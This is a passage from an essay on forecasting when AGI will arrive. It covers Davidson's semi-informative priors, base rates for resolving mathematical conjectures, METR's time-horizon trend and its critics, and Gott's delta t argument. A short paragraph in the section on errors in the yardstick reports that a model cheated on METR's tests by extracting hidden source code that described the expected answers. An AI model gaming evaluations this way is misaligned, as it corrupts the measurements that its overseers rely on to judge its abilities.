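A year in which a handful of people work on AI should count for less than a year in which tens of thousands do. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years spent on AI so far. He justifies the percentage with a standard economic model of research, in which

speed of progress = δ × L × A^φ.

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if past progress makes further progress easier, and negative if it makes it harder. During the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that φ is below 1. In that case, A grows as a fixed power of total researcher-years, so each 1% increase in total researcher-years raises A by a fixed percentage. If each such rise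 in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, a 1% increase in total researcher-years can serve as a trial.

He also needs a new first-trial probability. The number of researchers in the United States, adjusted for their effectiveness, grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. He chose the new value so that a field growing at that speed would get the same forecast as before. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, which makes each year of AI research worth about 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 years to 2020 then count as 159 and the 16 years to 2036 as 40, so the chance by 2036 is

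40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8%.

This is nearly double the 4.2% from calendar years. Past failures and future chances both get more weight, but the future chances have the larger effect when the starting estimate is low.

When total effort grows at a steady rate, the number of trials per year is constant, so the yearly chance still falls slowly with each failure. It rises only when growth speeds up. Suppose total effort had grown by 4.3% a year until 2012 and by 11% a year after that. After 56 failures, the yearly chance would have been 0.28% just before the change and 0.69% just after it. By 2026 it would have fallen only to 0.63%.

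If each researcher-year, rather than each percentage increase, had the same chance of success, and effort grew by 11% a year, the yearly chance would eventually settle at about 10%, however long the failures continued. The invention whose yearly effort doubled every two years behaved the same way. Davidson rejects the researcher-year definition because someone using it would be as hopeful after a thousand years of failure as after a hundred.

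His remaining definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far. To convert between research and computing power, he used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. That is about 5.5 halvings while total researcher-years roughly doubled, so he treated one doubling of research as worth five doublings of computing power.

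With his central first-trial probability, this implies an even chance of AGI within about 91 doublings, counted from the computing one dollar could buy in 1956. About 59 doublings had happened by 2020, when the largest system was GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train. If computing became a hundred times cheaper by 2036 and the largest training run then cost $100 million, there would be 11 more doublings, and the chance of AGI in that period would be 11/(91 + 59 + 11) = 7%. If the run cost $100 billion, he puts the chance at 13%.

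Davidson also tried a distribution with an end point. It spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between the computation a human brain does in two weeks and all the computation in animal nervous systems during evolution. As in the example of the desk with a missing letter, each order of magnitude that developers pass without AGI makes the next one more likely to produce it. This distribution gives about a 22% chance of AGI by 2036. Under Laplace's rule and its relatives, a failure can only lower the chance of success on the next trial, so Davidson advises against them for anyone confident that the event will happen by some definite point. The computing-power approach gives 15% when averaged with this estimate and two others based on biology.

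### The 8% estimate and the years since

To combine these forecasts, Davidson gives each a starting weight and then revises the weights to account for the failures. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. By 2020 the weights would be 7%, 36% and 56%, because 64 failures were less likely under the more optimistic forecasts. The chance by 2036 would be 9.5% with equal weights, but is 5.4% with the revised ones. The average chance falls for the same reason as the estimated decay rate of the unknown isotope.

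| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (yearly) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% later | 20% on 1956, 80% later |
| Starting weight on years / researcher-years / computing power | 50% / 30% / 0% | 30% / 30% / 30% | 10% / 40% / 40% |
| Starting weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036, judged at the end of 2020 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
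| AGI by 2100, judged at the end of 2020 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The low and high columns each combine several inputs that all shift the estimate in the same direction, and he set the weights by intuition, so the columns are not a confidence interval.

He also calculated that the central estimate would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI had still not arrived by 2025. Unless AGI is already here, as some people argue, the second figure now applies. Most of the fall comes from the shorter time left before 2036. With yearly trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is the number of years left divided by 379, so it drops from 16/379 to 11/379 over the five years. The chance in any one year barely changes, from 1 in 364 to 1 in 369.

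The 4.6% figure is far below most current forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for a similar standard of AI is 2030. The gap is large because Davidson deliberately left out evidence of how close AI systems are to AGI. His method counts every year without AGI as one failure, whether research stalled or nearly succeeded.

In 2021 he expected that evidence to lower the near-term chance, because AI was nowhere near human performance at tasks such as writing a novel, running a company or doing scientific research. That argument is much weaker now, at least for research. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AI models solved more than half of the First Proof problems, a set of research-level questions in mathematics, with varying amounts of human help. Anyone using the 4.6% figure in 2026 would want to take this result into account.

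The progress makes the original 8% less useful as a starting point, because it is so informative that the final forecast depends mostly on how one interprets it, and hardly at all on whether one began at 4% or 8%. This doesn't show that the 8% was wrong, since it was meant for someone without such information.

### Is there such a thing as a first trial?

A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the method worthless because it assumes the same chance of success in every trial. He gave the example of the light bulb, which thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on for centuries without success. By the early nineteenth century Humphry Davy had a short-lived version, and dozens of designs existed before Thomas Edison's. On this view, an invention has essentially no chance until its prerequisites are in place, and soon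 afterwards it is nearly inevitable. Another commenter replied that Edison found his filament by trial and error, testing thousands of plant materials. The first commenter answered that Edison's tests were only the last short stretch of a much longer effort.

I think the historical point is right, but it is a weaker objection than the commenter supposed. A forecaster who is sure there is a sharp threshold but has no idea when researchers will reach it still has to spread her probability over many years. That spread may look much like one derived from a constant unknown chance. Davidson makes a similar defence and expands on it in a reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report. He treats the distribution over dates as the thing to judge, and the trials as one convenient way to produce it.

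He also tested models in which AGI needs several independent achievements. In these, the yearly chance starts close to zero, rises for some decades and then slowly falls. If each model gives AGI a 25% chance in the first century, the chance by 2036 is 4.2% with one achievement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The differences are small because the person in isolation doesn't know how many achievements are still missing, and there may be only one. If they knew the number, the chance by 2036 under Laplace's rule would be 20% with one achievement missing and 0.8% with three independent ones missing.

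The same LessWrong commenter objected that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and so has no sensible probability. A forecaster can avoid this problem by starting with the chance of success over the first century and working backwards, so that the forecast doesn't depend on what happened in 1957. If that chance is 25%, the first-trial probability is 1/300 for yearly trials and about 1/3600 for monthly ones, and the later forecasts are the same. Ada and Byron, the two seismologists who disagreed about the length of a trial, could have settled their dispute this way. The forecaster still has to choose when the century starts, but this choice hardly affects the result when the first-trial probability is low.

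The choice of reference class is harder to defend. The four classes allow rates anywhere from 1/3000 to 1/50, and reviewers suggested other classes. None of the four is sensitive to small changes in the goal, so a goal slightly harder than AGI would probably get the same rate unless the forecaster adjusted it by hand. Laplace's rule has the same problem. Anyone choosing a class in 2021 also knew that AGI had not arrived. If this knowledge made a low rate seem more natural, the years without AGI were counted twice, once in choosing the rate and again in updating it.

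Hanson (2020) contrasted papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers that scatter them and make readers search, in *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*. The published version does list its main inputs near the beginning, and readers can change them in an online tool. Doing so shows that much of the answer comes from X.

Another external reviewer doubted that a single probability was the right output, since it hides how little confidence lies behind it. This can affect decisions. Suppose that funding safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, while keeping the money is worth 1 either way. AGI is far off in four of five equally credible forecasts and near in the fifth. On average, funding is worth 3/5 and keeping the money is worth 1, so a funder who goes by the average keeps the money. But if the fifth forecast is right, she ends up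 2 worse off than if she had funded the research, whereas funding it can leave her at most 1 worse off than keeping the money. A funder who wants to make her largest possible regret as small as she can would therefore fund the research. The same 20% chance supports either decision, depending on how the funder treats disagreement among forecasts.

### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematical conjectures are the class with the best data, though Davidson found them the least informative about AGI. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) took conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians proposed each one and when they settled it, if they had. Many were still open, so the study used the Kaplan–Meier method, which treats an open conjecture as unresolved up to the present and makes no assumption about what happens to it later.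 The survival function closely fits an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which implies a hazard rate of about 0.6% a year, or 1 in 170.

On this curve, a conjecture open for a century has a median remaining wait of 117 years, the same as one proposed yesterday. This is a little surprising because conjectures differ in difficulty, so the rate should drop with age, as it did in Proschan's pooled data on air conditioners. Perhaps the growing number of mathematicians has roughly cancelled that effect. The constant rate may also be an accident of the sample, which AI Impacts warns is thin at the longest durations.

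The sample has other biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone has proved it, which would make the rate look too high. Very hard conjectures also tend to become famous, which makes the rate too low for ordinary conjectures.

Nuño Sempere's test of Laplace's rule on 206 open conjectures could help show whether the chance of solving a conjecture depends on how long it has been open. If each conjecture had a constant 1 in 170 chance of being solved per year, we would expect between three and four solutions within three years. Sempere expected 6 to 16 based on the conjectures' ages.

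### Whether AI has broken the old rate

Both forecasts assume that mathematicians will keep working much as they have. Since 2025, AI systems have solved several problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind hundreds of them. One of OpenAI's GPT models solved problem 1196, which Erdős posed in 1966, according to Nature. Physics World reports that OpenAI has also used AI to disprove Erdős's planar unit distance conjecture.

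A few famous successes can't establish a rate, because we hear about the problems that models solved and not the ones they tried and failed to solve. A better test takes a fixed list of problems and counts how many are solved. In May 2026, AlphaProof Nexus, a system that searches for formal proofs, resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems. At a rate of 1 in 170 a year, about two of those problems would be resolved each year, so this one effort resolved as many as we would expect in more than four years. The same system proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, which are mostly more obscure than the Erdős problems.

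The comparison is rough because the old rate comes from conjectures famous enough to appear on Wikipedia, whereas many Erdős problems have had little attention, and some had already been solved without much notice. Scientific American reports that AI has mostly helped with these problems through a kind of literature search, though in at least two cases a model produced an original proof with little human input. When a search finds an old proof, the problem's status changes on a website even though mathematicians solved it years earlier.

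Human effort on Erdős problems has also risen. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and took six months' leave in 2024 to do mathematics, partly because language models were improving fast. He is now among the most active commenters on the main website for Erdős problems, which many others joined in the autumn of 2025. Some of the recent solutions therefore probably needed no AI, though AI may have helped attract the people who found them.

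Claimed solutions also need checking. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, the mathematician Terence Tao warns that AI-written arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong. A computer-verified formal proof avoids most of this problem, as long as the formal statement matches the original question.

The rate has probably risen for Erdős problems, and it would be odd if famous conjectures were unaffected. Measuring the increase would require repeating the 2020 study with a fixed list and several more years of data. Even then, the first few years could be misleading, because a new tool may quickly solve the problems that suit it and leave the rest as hard as before. The rate would then jump and fall back.

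A higher rate would not justify raising the first-trial probability for AGI, because that probability is what someone should have estimated in 1956, when people had to settle conjectures without help from AI.

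## Forecasting from measured progress toward a threshold

In his method, Davidson deliberately leaves out how close AI systems have come to AGI, but other forecasters start from that evidence. Lacking a base rate, they choose a quantity that rises as the event approaches, measure how fast it is rising, and guess the threshold it must reach.

If a reservoir overflows at 40 metres and the water is at 30 metres and rising by a metre a day, an engineer can expect it to overflow in ten days, even if it has never overflowed before. The same calculation can't be made for AGI because nobody knows the threshold.

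### METR's time horizon

Many AI forecasters use the 50% time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. The model may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours. To measure time horizons, Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed human experts on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how often AI models succeeded at them.

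Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. METR runs each model about eight times on each task, then fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β).

Here t is the human time, H is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of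 tasks and got a doubling time of 6.5 months for the full series, but 4.3 months since 2023.

### From a trend to a date

Suppose a forecaster guesses that AGI will arrive when the horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. If D is the doubling time, then

waiting time = D × log₂(threshold / present horizon).

The horizon has to grow 125-fold from 16 hours, which takes about 7 doublings. That would take about 28 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and about 49 months if it doubles every seven.

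An error in the threshold changes the forecast less than the same percentage error in the doubling time. If the true threshold is ten times higher, at 20,000 hours, the horizon needs 3.3 more doublings, which add 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion.

The forecaster also has to decide how reliable the AI must be. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low standard, and that METR's tasks cover only software. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a way to estimate how much the horizon shrinks when the required success rate is higher. He found that a simple model fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve does. In his model, an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, so its success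 rate falls exponentially with task length. The horizon at success rate p is then ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, which makes it about a third as long at 80% success, a seventh at 90% and a seventieth at 99%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter compared with the model's third.

If AGI has to complete 2,000-hour tasks 99% of the time, the forecaster has to add 6.1 doublings, which raises her estimates from 28 to 52 months and from 49 to 92 months.

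People fail at long tasks too, so 99% may be too strict a requirement. In METR's tests, human success fell to about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply 0.4% success on twelve-hour tasks (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which does not follow from his model), but the observed rate was still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at recovering from their mistakes. The slow decline may also come from pooling people of different ability, as Proschan's air conditioners seemed to improve with age when their data were pooled.

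### A range of thresholds

METR's data contain no evidence for a threshold of 2,000 hours in particular, so a careful forecaster spreads her belief over a range of thresholds. Suppose she thinks the threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the next 17 doublings, which run from 16 hours to about 2 million hours, or a thousand years of full-time work. If she is also unsure which doubling time will hold, she can average the forecasts for the two doubling times, as in the last column.

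| | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Either, with equal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 7 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| Median | 34 months | 60 months | 43 months |
| 90th percentile | 61 months | 107 months | 95 months |
| Chance of AGI within 28 months | 41% | 24% | 32% |

With a single threshold, the forecast date for AGI was 28 months away. With a range of thresholds, it is anywhere from nine months to eight years away, and that interval covers only 80% of the probability. She also chose how to spread the probability across thresholds, and her choice makes a threshold between 16 and 32 hours as likely as one between one million and two million hours.

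### What a delay shows

Suppose the horizon reaches 2,000 hours and AGI has not arrived. A forecaster whose only guess was 2,000 hours now knows that the threshold is higher, but she needs a new estimate of where it is. The forecaster with the range can rule out the 7 doublings that have passed, so the chance for each of the remaining 10 rises from 6% to 10%, as it does for the unopened drawers of the desk.

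How the remaining time changes depends on the speed of the trend. In the slowing case below, the forecaster knows from the start that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes a fifth longer than the one before.

| Horizon reached without AGI | Median remaining time, steady trend | Median remaining time, slowing trend |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 34 months | 74 months |
| About 2,000 hours | 20 months | 107 months |
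| About 65,000 hours | 10 months | 103 months |

On the steady trend, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours after 28 months, and the median wait has fallen by 14 months. On the slowing trend, it reaches 2,000 hours after 52 months, and the median wait has grown by almost three years. The wait grows because each remaining doubling takes longer than the last, even though each one still rules out the same part of the range.

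In general, if k counts the doublings so far, the hazard rate is

h(t) = r(k) × (doublings per year),

where r(k) is the chance that the next doubling reaches the threshold, given that none has yet. With a uniform range r(k) rises, but the hazard rate still falls if the trend slows faster than r(k) rises.

Steady progress therefore doesn't shorten every forecaster's expected wait. Suppose a forecaster gives each doubling a 10% chance of reaching the threshold, however many earlier doublings have failed. Her probability distribution for the threshold, in hours, is then Pareto, with no upper limit. At one doubling every four months, her median wait is 26 months now, and it will still be 26 months after any number of further doublings that don't reach the threshold. To expect the wait to shrink, she needs a reason to think very high thresholds are unlikely.

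The passage of time alone does not rule out any of these thresholds. If the horizon stayed at 16 hours for the next 28 months, the absence of AGI would not be evidence that the threshold is higher, but the stall would be good evidence that the trend had broken.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) applies this method in much more detail. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published the model and has updated its forecasts through 2026. The model's milestones include the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding, and superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

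The model extrapolates the time horizon against *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, rather than against calendar time. A user chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the trend in horizons gives the effective compute required. The model uses the time horizon only to set this requirement. A forecast of computing power and research then gives the date when developers will have that much effective compute. As AI does more of the coding, software research speeds up, so effective compute grows faster.

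The forecast depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last. The effect is easiest to see if the doublings are measured in months instead of effective compute, starting with one that takes four months.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 7 doublings | Time for 17 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 21 months | 33 months |
| Same length | 28 months | 68 months |
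| 10% longer | 38 months | 162 months |

For a threshold 7 doublings away, the assumption about how the doubling time changes shifts the date by less than a year and a half. For one 17 doublings away, the wait could be less than three years or more than thirteen, depending on that assumption. If each doubling kept taking 10% less time than the last, the horizon would pass every finite length within 40 months. No physical process could sustain that, so a forecaster who assumes shrinking doubling times has to say when the shortening stops.

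According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this one parameter can move the AI Futures Project's forecast of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The note treats that sensitivity as a flaw and offers a model with 8 parameters instead of 33. Zvi Mowshowitz also warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move the dates dramatically.

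Past horizons are consistent with more than one value of the parameter. The fall in the doubling time from about seven months to about four may mean that doublings are getting steadily easier. It may also have been a single jump when developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for correct answers.

### Whether the trend will last

All these calculations assume that the growth will continue. *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that the present pace cannot last much longer. Developers have increased computing power by spending far more money each year and buying a growing share of the world's chips and electricity. Around the end of the decade, they would need more money, chips and electricity than they could plausibly get. If AGI has not arrived by then, progress slows and the chance of AGI in any one year falls.

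The uniform range shows how such a peak arises. Suppose the horizon doubles three times a year from 2027 to 2030 and then only once every two years. If AGI has not already arrived, its chance of arriving in a given year rises from 18% in 2027 to 21% in 2028, 27% in 2029 and 38% in 2030, then falls to 10% in 2031. This forecast has a near window and a long tail, like the earlier one with a 60% chance in ten years, and the slower doubling explains why the window ends when it does. A longer queue for chips would end the window sooner, and better software could extend it.

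Ord also expects scaling to slow. Companies could at first redirect existing chip production toward AI, but after that they have to wait for new factories. Text written by people is limited too, since a year of new books and papers adds little to the existing stock. He therefore doubts that the tenfold increases of recent years will keep coming as quickly.

So far METR's measurements show no slowdown. At the start of 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she had forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80% chance of more than 15 hours. By early March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought that forecast was much too conservative.

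Some evidence from inside one company also suggests that progress has sped up. METR researchers worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and none of it to faster growth in computing power. If that is right, slower growth in computing power need not slow progress by the same amount. METR also saw no major obstacle to progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion, and twelve months would not reach the end of the decade.

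Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) thinks the report "is missing too much", and Cotra, who now works at METR, also wants much more concrete evidence.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential trend eventually flattens but argues that knowing this doesn't help anyone predict when. He lists forecasters who predicted the flattening too early. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and official energy forecasters repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would too. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted flattening curves to METR's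 horizons, and the next AI model's horizon was far above their prediction.

A list of failures can't show how often such forecasts fail, because it leaves out the ones that came true. Alexander himself gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for something faster. An engineer and an economist together might have predicted that. Alexander advises modelling AI in the same way if possible, and anyone who argues from chips and electricity is trying to do so.

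For people who trust no such model, Alexander uses the Lindy effect. Counting from 2019, the trend in AI was seven years old, so he expects it to last about seven more, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. The 22% comes from a Pareto distribution with exponent 1 (1 − 7/9 ≈ 0.22), which makes seven years the median remaining time. Alexander also calls it the average, but the mean is seven years only if the exponent is 2, and the chance of an end within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%.

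The starting date matters just as much. If the trend is the faster doubling that METR measures from 2023, it was only three years old, and even with exponent 1 it had a 40% chance of ending within two years. This faster trend began when an older one sped up. Alexander's rule gives the time until a trend changes, and that change can be a speedup or a slowdown.

Both choices affect the forecast of 2,000 hours, which depends on doublings every four months continuing for 28 months. With exponent 1, a seven-year-old trend has a 75% chance of lasting that long, and a three-year-old one has a 56% chance.

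### Errors in the yardstick

Even the present horizon is uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a gap of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the faster rate. The interval is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were designed to take a person 16 hours or more, so METR has few failures to use in estimating the task length at which a stronger model succeeds 50% of the time.

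Cheating can also make a model's horizon hard to measure. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR scores such runs, and METR trusts none of these values.

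The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the faster rate, an error of that size would shift the forecast date by only about five months. But if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could be wrong as well, and ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

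Other critics object to the tasks themselves. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls them contrived and the sample of human testers small and biased. METR has acknowledged that computers can score its tasks automatically, that none requires working with other agents, and that mistakes in most of them matter less than they would in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, he estimates that the real horizon is 33 times shorter at OpenAI and 41 times shorter at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate. Naam also argues that the gap is widening.

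OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Assuming Ord's constant failure rate, both changes imply that the 50% horizon nearly doubled in seven months, to about three hours. Reaching 2,000 hours would take another 9.4 doublings, or almost six years at that pace instead of 28 months.

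The two forecasts can use different thresholds, though. An AI that could finish 2,000 hours of real research unaided would be more capable than one that could pass an automatically scored 2,000-hour test, so the threshold for real work may be lower. OpenAI's average also combines very different success rates. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models.

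METR has begun adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report the results of METR's November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and Newsroom America summarises them in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

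These results suggest that the horizon on checkable tasks might keep doubling without ever leading to AGI. A forecaster can allow for this, just as the searcher allowed for the possibility that the letter was not in the desk. Suppose she gives a 20% chance that no horizon on METR's scale is enough for AGI, and spreads the other 80% evenly over the 17 doublings. If 12 of them pass without AGI, that 20% rises to 46%.

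## Predicting how long something will last from its age alone

Scott Alexander expected a seven-year-old trend in AI to last about seven more years, based only on its age. J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, had proposed the same arithmetic in 1993 as a way to predict how long almost anything will last. His delta t argument assumes that we are probably not observing a thing at a special moment in its life, so its present age gives probabilities for how much longer it will last. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, the paper in which he published the argument, puts the total lifetime of the human species at between 0.2 million and 8 million years, with 95% confidence, based only on the fact that humans have existed for about 200,000 years.

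### From a random moment to a range

Let T be a thing's total lifetime, t_past its present age and t_future its remaining time. Gott assumes that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the lifetime. The share that has already passed, t_past/T, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and there is a 95% chance that it lies between 1/40 and 39/40. If only 1/40 of the lifetime has passed, the remaining time is 39 times the age. If 39/40 has passed, the remaining time is 1/39 of the age. So, with 95% probability,

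t_past/39 < t_future < 39 × t_past.

Other ranges follow in the same way. The remaining time is at least Y times the age if no more than 1/(1 + Y) of the lifetime has passed, which gives

P(t_future ≥ Y × t_past) = 1/(1 + Y).

With Y = 1, the probability is one half, so the median remaining time equals the age. The distribution is again Pareto with exponent 1.

In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2000) quotes Gott's account of first using the argument as a tourist at the Berlin Wall in 1969. The Wall was eight years old, and the date of Gott's trip had nothing to do with its history. He therefore gave himself a 50% chance of being in the middle half of its existence, in which case it would last for another third to three times its age, or 2⅔ to 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

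Gott (1993) thinks we can usually assume that we are observing something at an ordinary moment in its lifetime because, by definition, few of the places an observer could be are special. But Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, would not use the formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come to see it begin.

### Seventy years without AGI

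For the 70 years of AI research since Dartmouth, Gott's formula gives the same forecast as the time-invariant form of Laplace's rule. The median remaining time is 70 years, with a 12.5% chance that AGI arrives within ten years and a 25% chance that it arrives within about 23. The 95% interval runs from 1.8 to 2,730 years, and each further year without AGI adds 39 years to the upper limit.

The wait could also end without AGI. Gott counts a thing as over when it stops existing or when nobody is left to observe it. In 1996 he predicted when the Chicago White Sox would next win baseball's World Series, provided the team still existed. Similarly, the period of AI research without AGI would end if everyone gave up the research, so the 12.5% covers both that outcome and the arrival of AGI.

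People also probably don't forecast AGI at random moments during the wait for it. The people at Dartmouth were there at the start, like guests at a wedding, so Gott's own exception rules out a forecast in 1957 that AGI was probably a year away. Far more people forecast AGI today than in 1980, partly because AI has improved so quickly. If signs that AGI is close attract forecasters, most forecasts will come late in the wait, and the formula will tend to overestimate the time left.

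Counting research effort instead of years can allow for the growing number of researchers. A researcher-year picked at random is as likely to fall in the first half of all the effort there will ever be as in the second, so the median remaining time is again the time the total effort so far takes to double. At the 11% yearly growth that Davidson used, the median is 6.6 years instead of 70, and the 95% interval runs from three months to 35 years.

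The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same change of clock for the human species in *The Doomsday Argument*, counting births because the population has grown. But the delta t argument does not determine which clock is right for AGI, and these two clocks give medians that differ by a factor of ten.

### The prior behind the formula

The derivation above has no prior, which critics soon pointed out. In 1994 Gott endorsed a Bayesian version that one of them, P. Buch, had suggested. It starts with a prior density for the total lifetime proportional to 1/T, which gives equal weight to every doubling of the lifetime. If the lifetime is T, a random moment is equally likely to find the thing at any age up to T, so the likelihood of finding it at its present age is proportional to 1/T. Multiplying the two gives 1/T² for lifetimes longer than the present age and zero for shorter ones. Rescaled to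 a total of 100%, this becomes

t_past/T², for T > t_past.

The chance that T exceeds (1 + Y) × t_past is again 1/(1 + Y).

Gott compares this to a puzzle that Harold Jeffreys published in 1939. A traveller in a strange town sees a tram numbered 100 and wonders how many trams the town has, assuming their numbers run from 1. If the prior and the likelihood are both 1/n, where n is the number of trams, there is a 50% chance of at least 200 trams and a 10% chance of at least 1,000.

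The priors also explain why Gott's formula matches the time-invariant form of Laplace's rule. With a known hazard rate λ, the density of T is λe^(−λT). Sevilla and Erdil first weighted the rates by 1/λ, then added a virtual success, which made the weights constant. Averaging over the rates with each set of weights gives

∫₀^∞ λe^(−λT) × (1/λ) dλ = 1/T,

∫₀^∞ λe^(−λT) dλ = 1/T².

The first result is Gott's prior, and the second is his prior multiplied by his likelihood. Gott's assumption that we observe something at a random moment in its lifetime therefore has the same effect as adding the virtual success.

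### Plays, presidents and prime ministers

Gott tested the formula on the day his paper appeared, 27 May 1993. He found 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows listed in *The New Yorker*, telephoned the theatres to ask how long each show had been open, and later noted when they closed. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the 95% limits. By 2016, according to Ord, 42 had closed, still all within the limits. If each prediction had an independent 95% chance of being right, the probability of a perfect record over 42 shows would be about 12%, so the result is slightly better than expected but not suspicious.

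He also followed the 313 heads of state and government who were in power that day. If we assume that nobody stays in office past the age of 100, the formula was right about 295 and wrong about 17, with one undecided, which is a success rate of 94.6% among the decided cases.

These results match Gott's prediction, but they provide little evidence that his formula gives the right probability for a show whose age we know. The formula fails only when the test date falls in the first or last fortieth of a run. If the date has no special connection to the runs, the formula should fail for about 5% of them, whether shows usually close within a month or last for decades. The tests are therefore evidence that 27 May 1993 had no special connection to the runs of the shows and governments tested. To test the probability for shows of known age, we would have to sort a large number of shows by age and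 check whether the limits hold as often for those that have just opened as for those that have run for years.

The predicted range is also very wide, with an upper limit 1,521 times the lower. *Marisol* had been open for seven days, so its predicted remaining run was between about four hours and nine months. It lasted ten more days. *Cats* had run for 3,885 days, so its predicted remaining run was between 100 days and 415 years. It closed after another 2,663 days.

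Better information narrows the range, as Gott shows for Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days.

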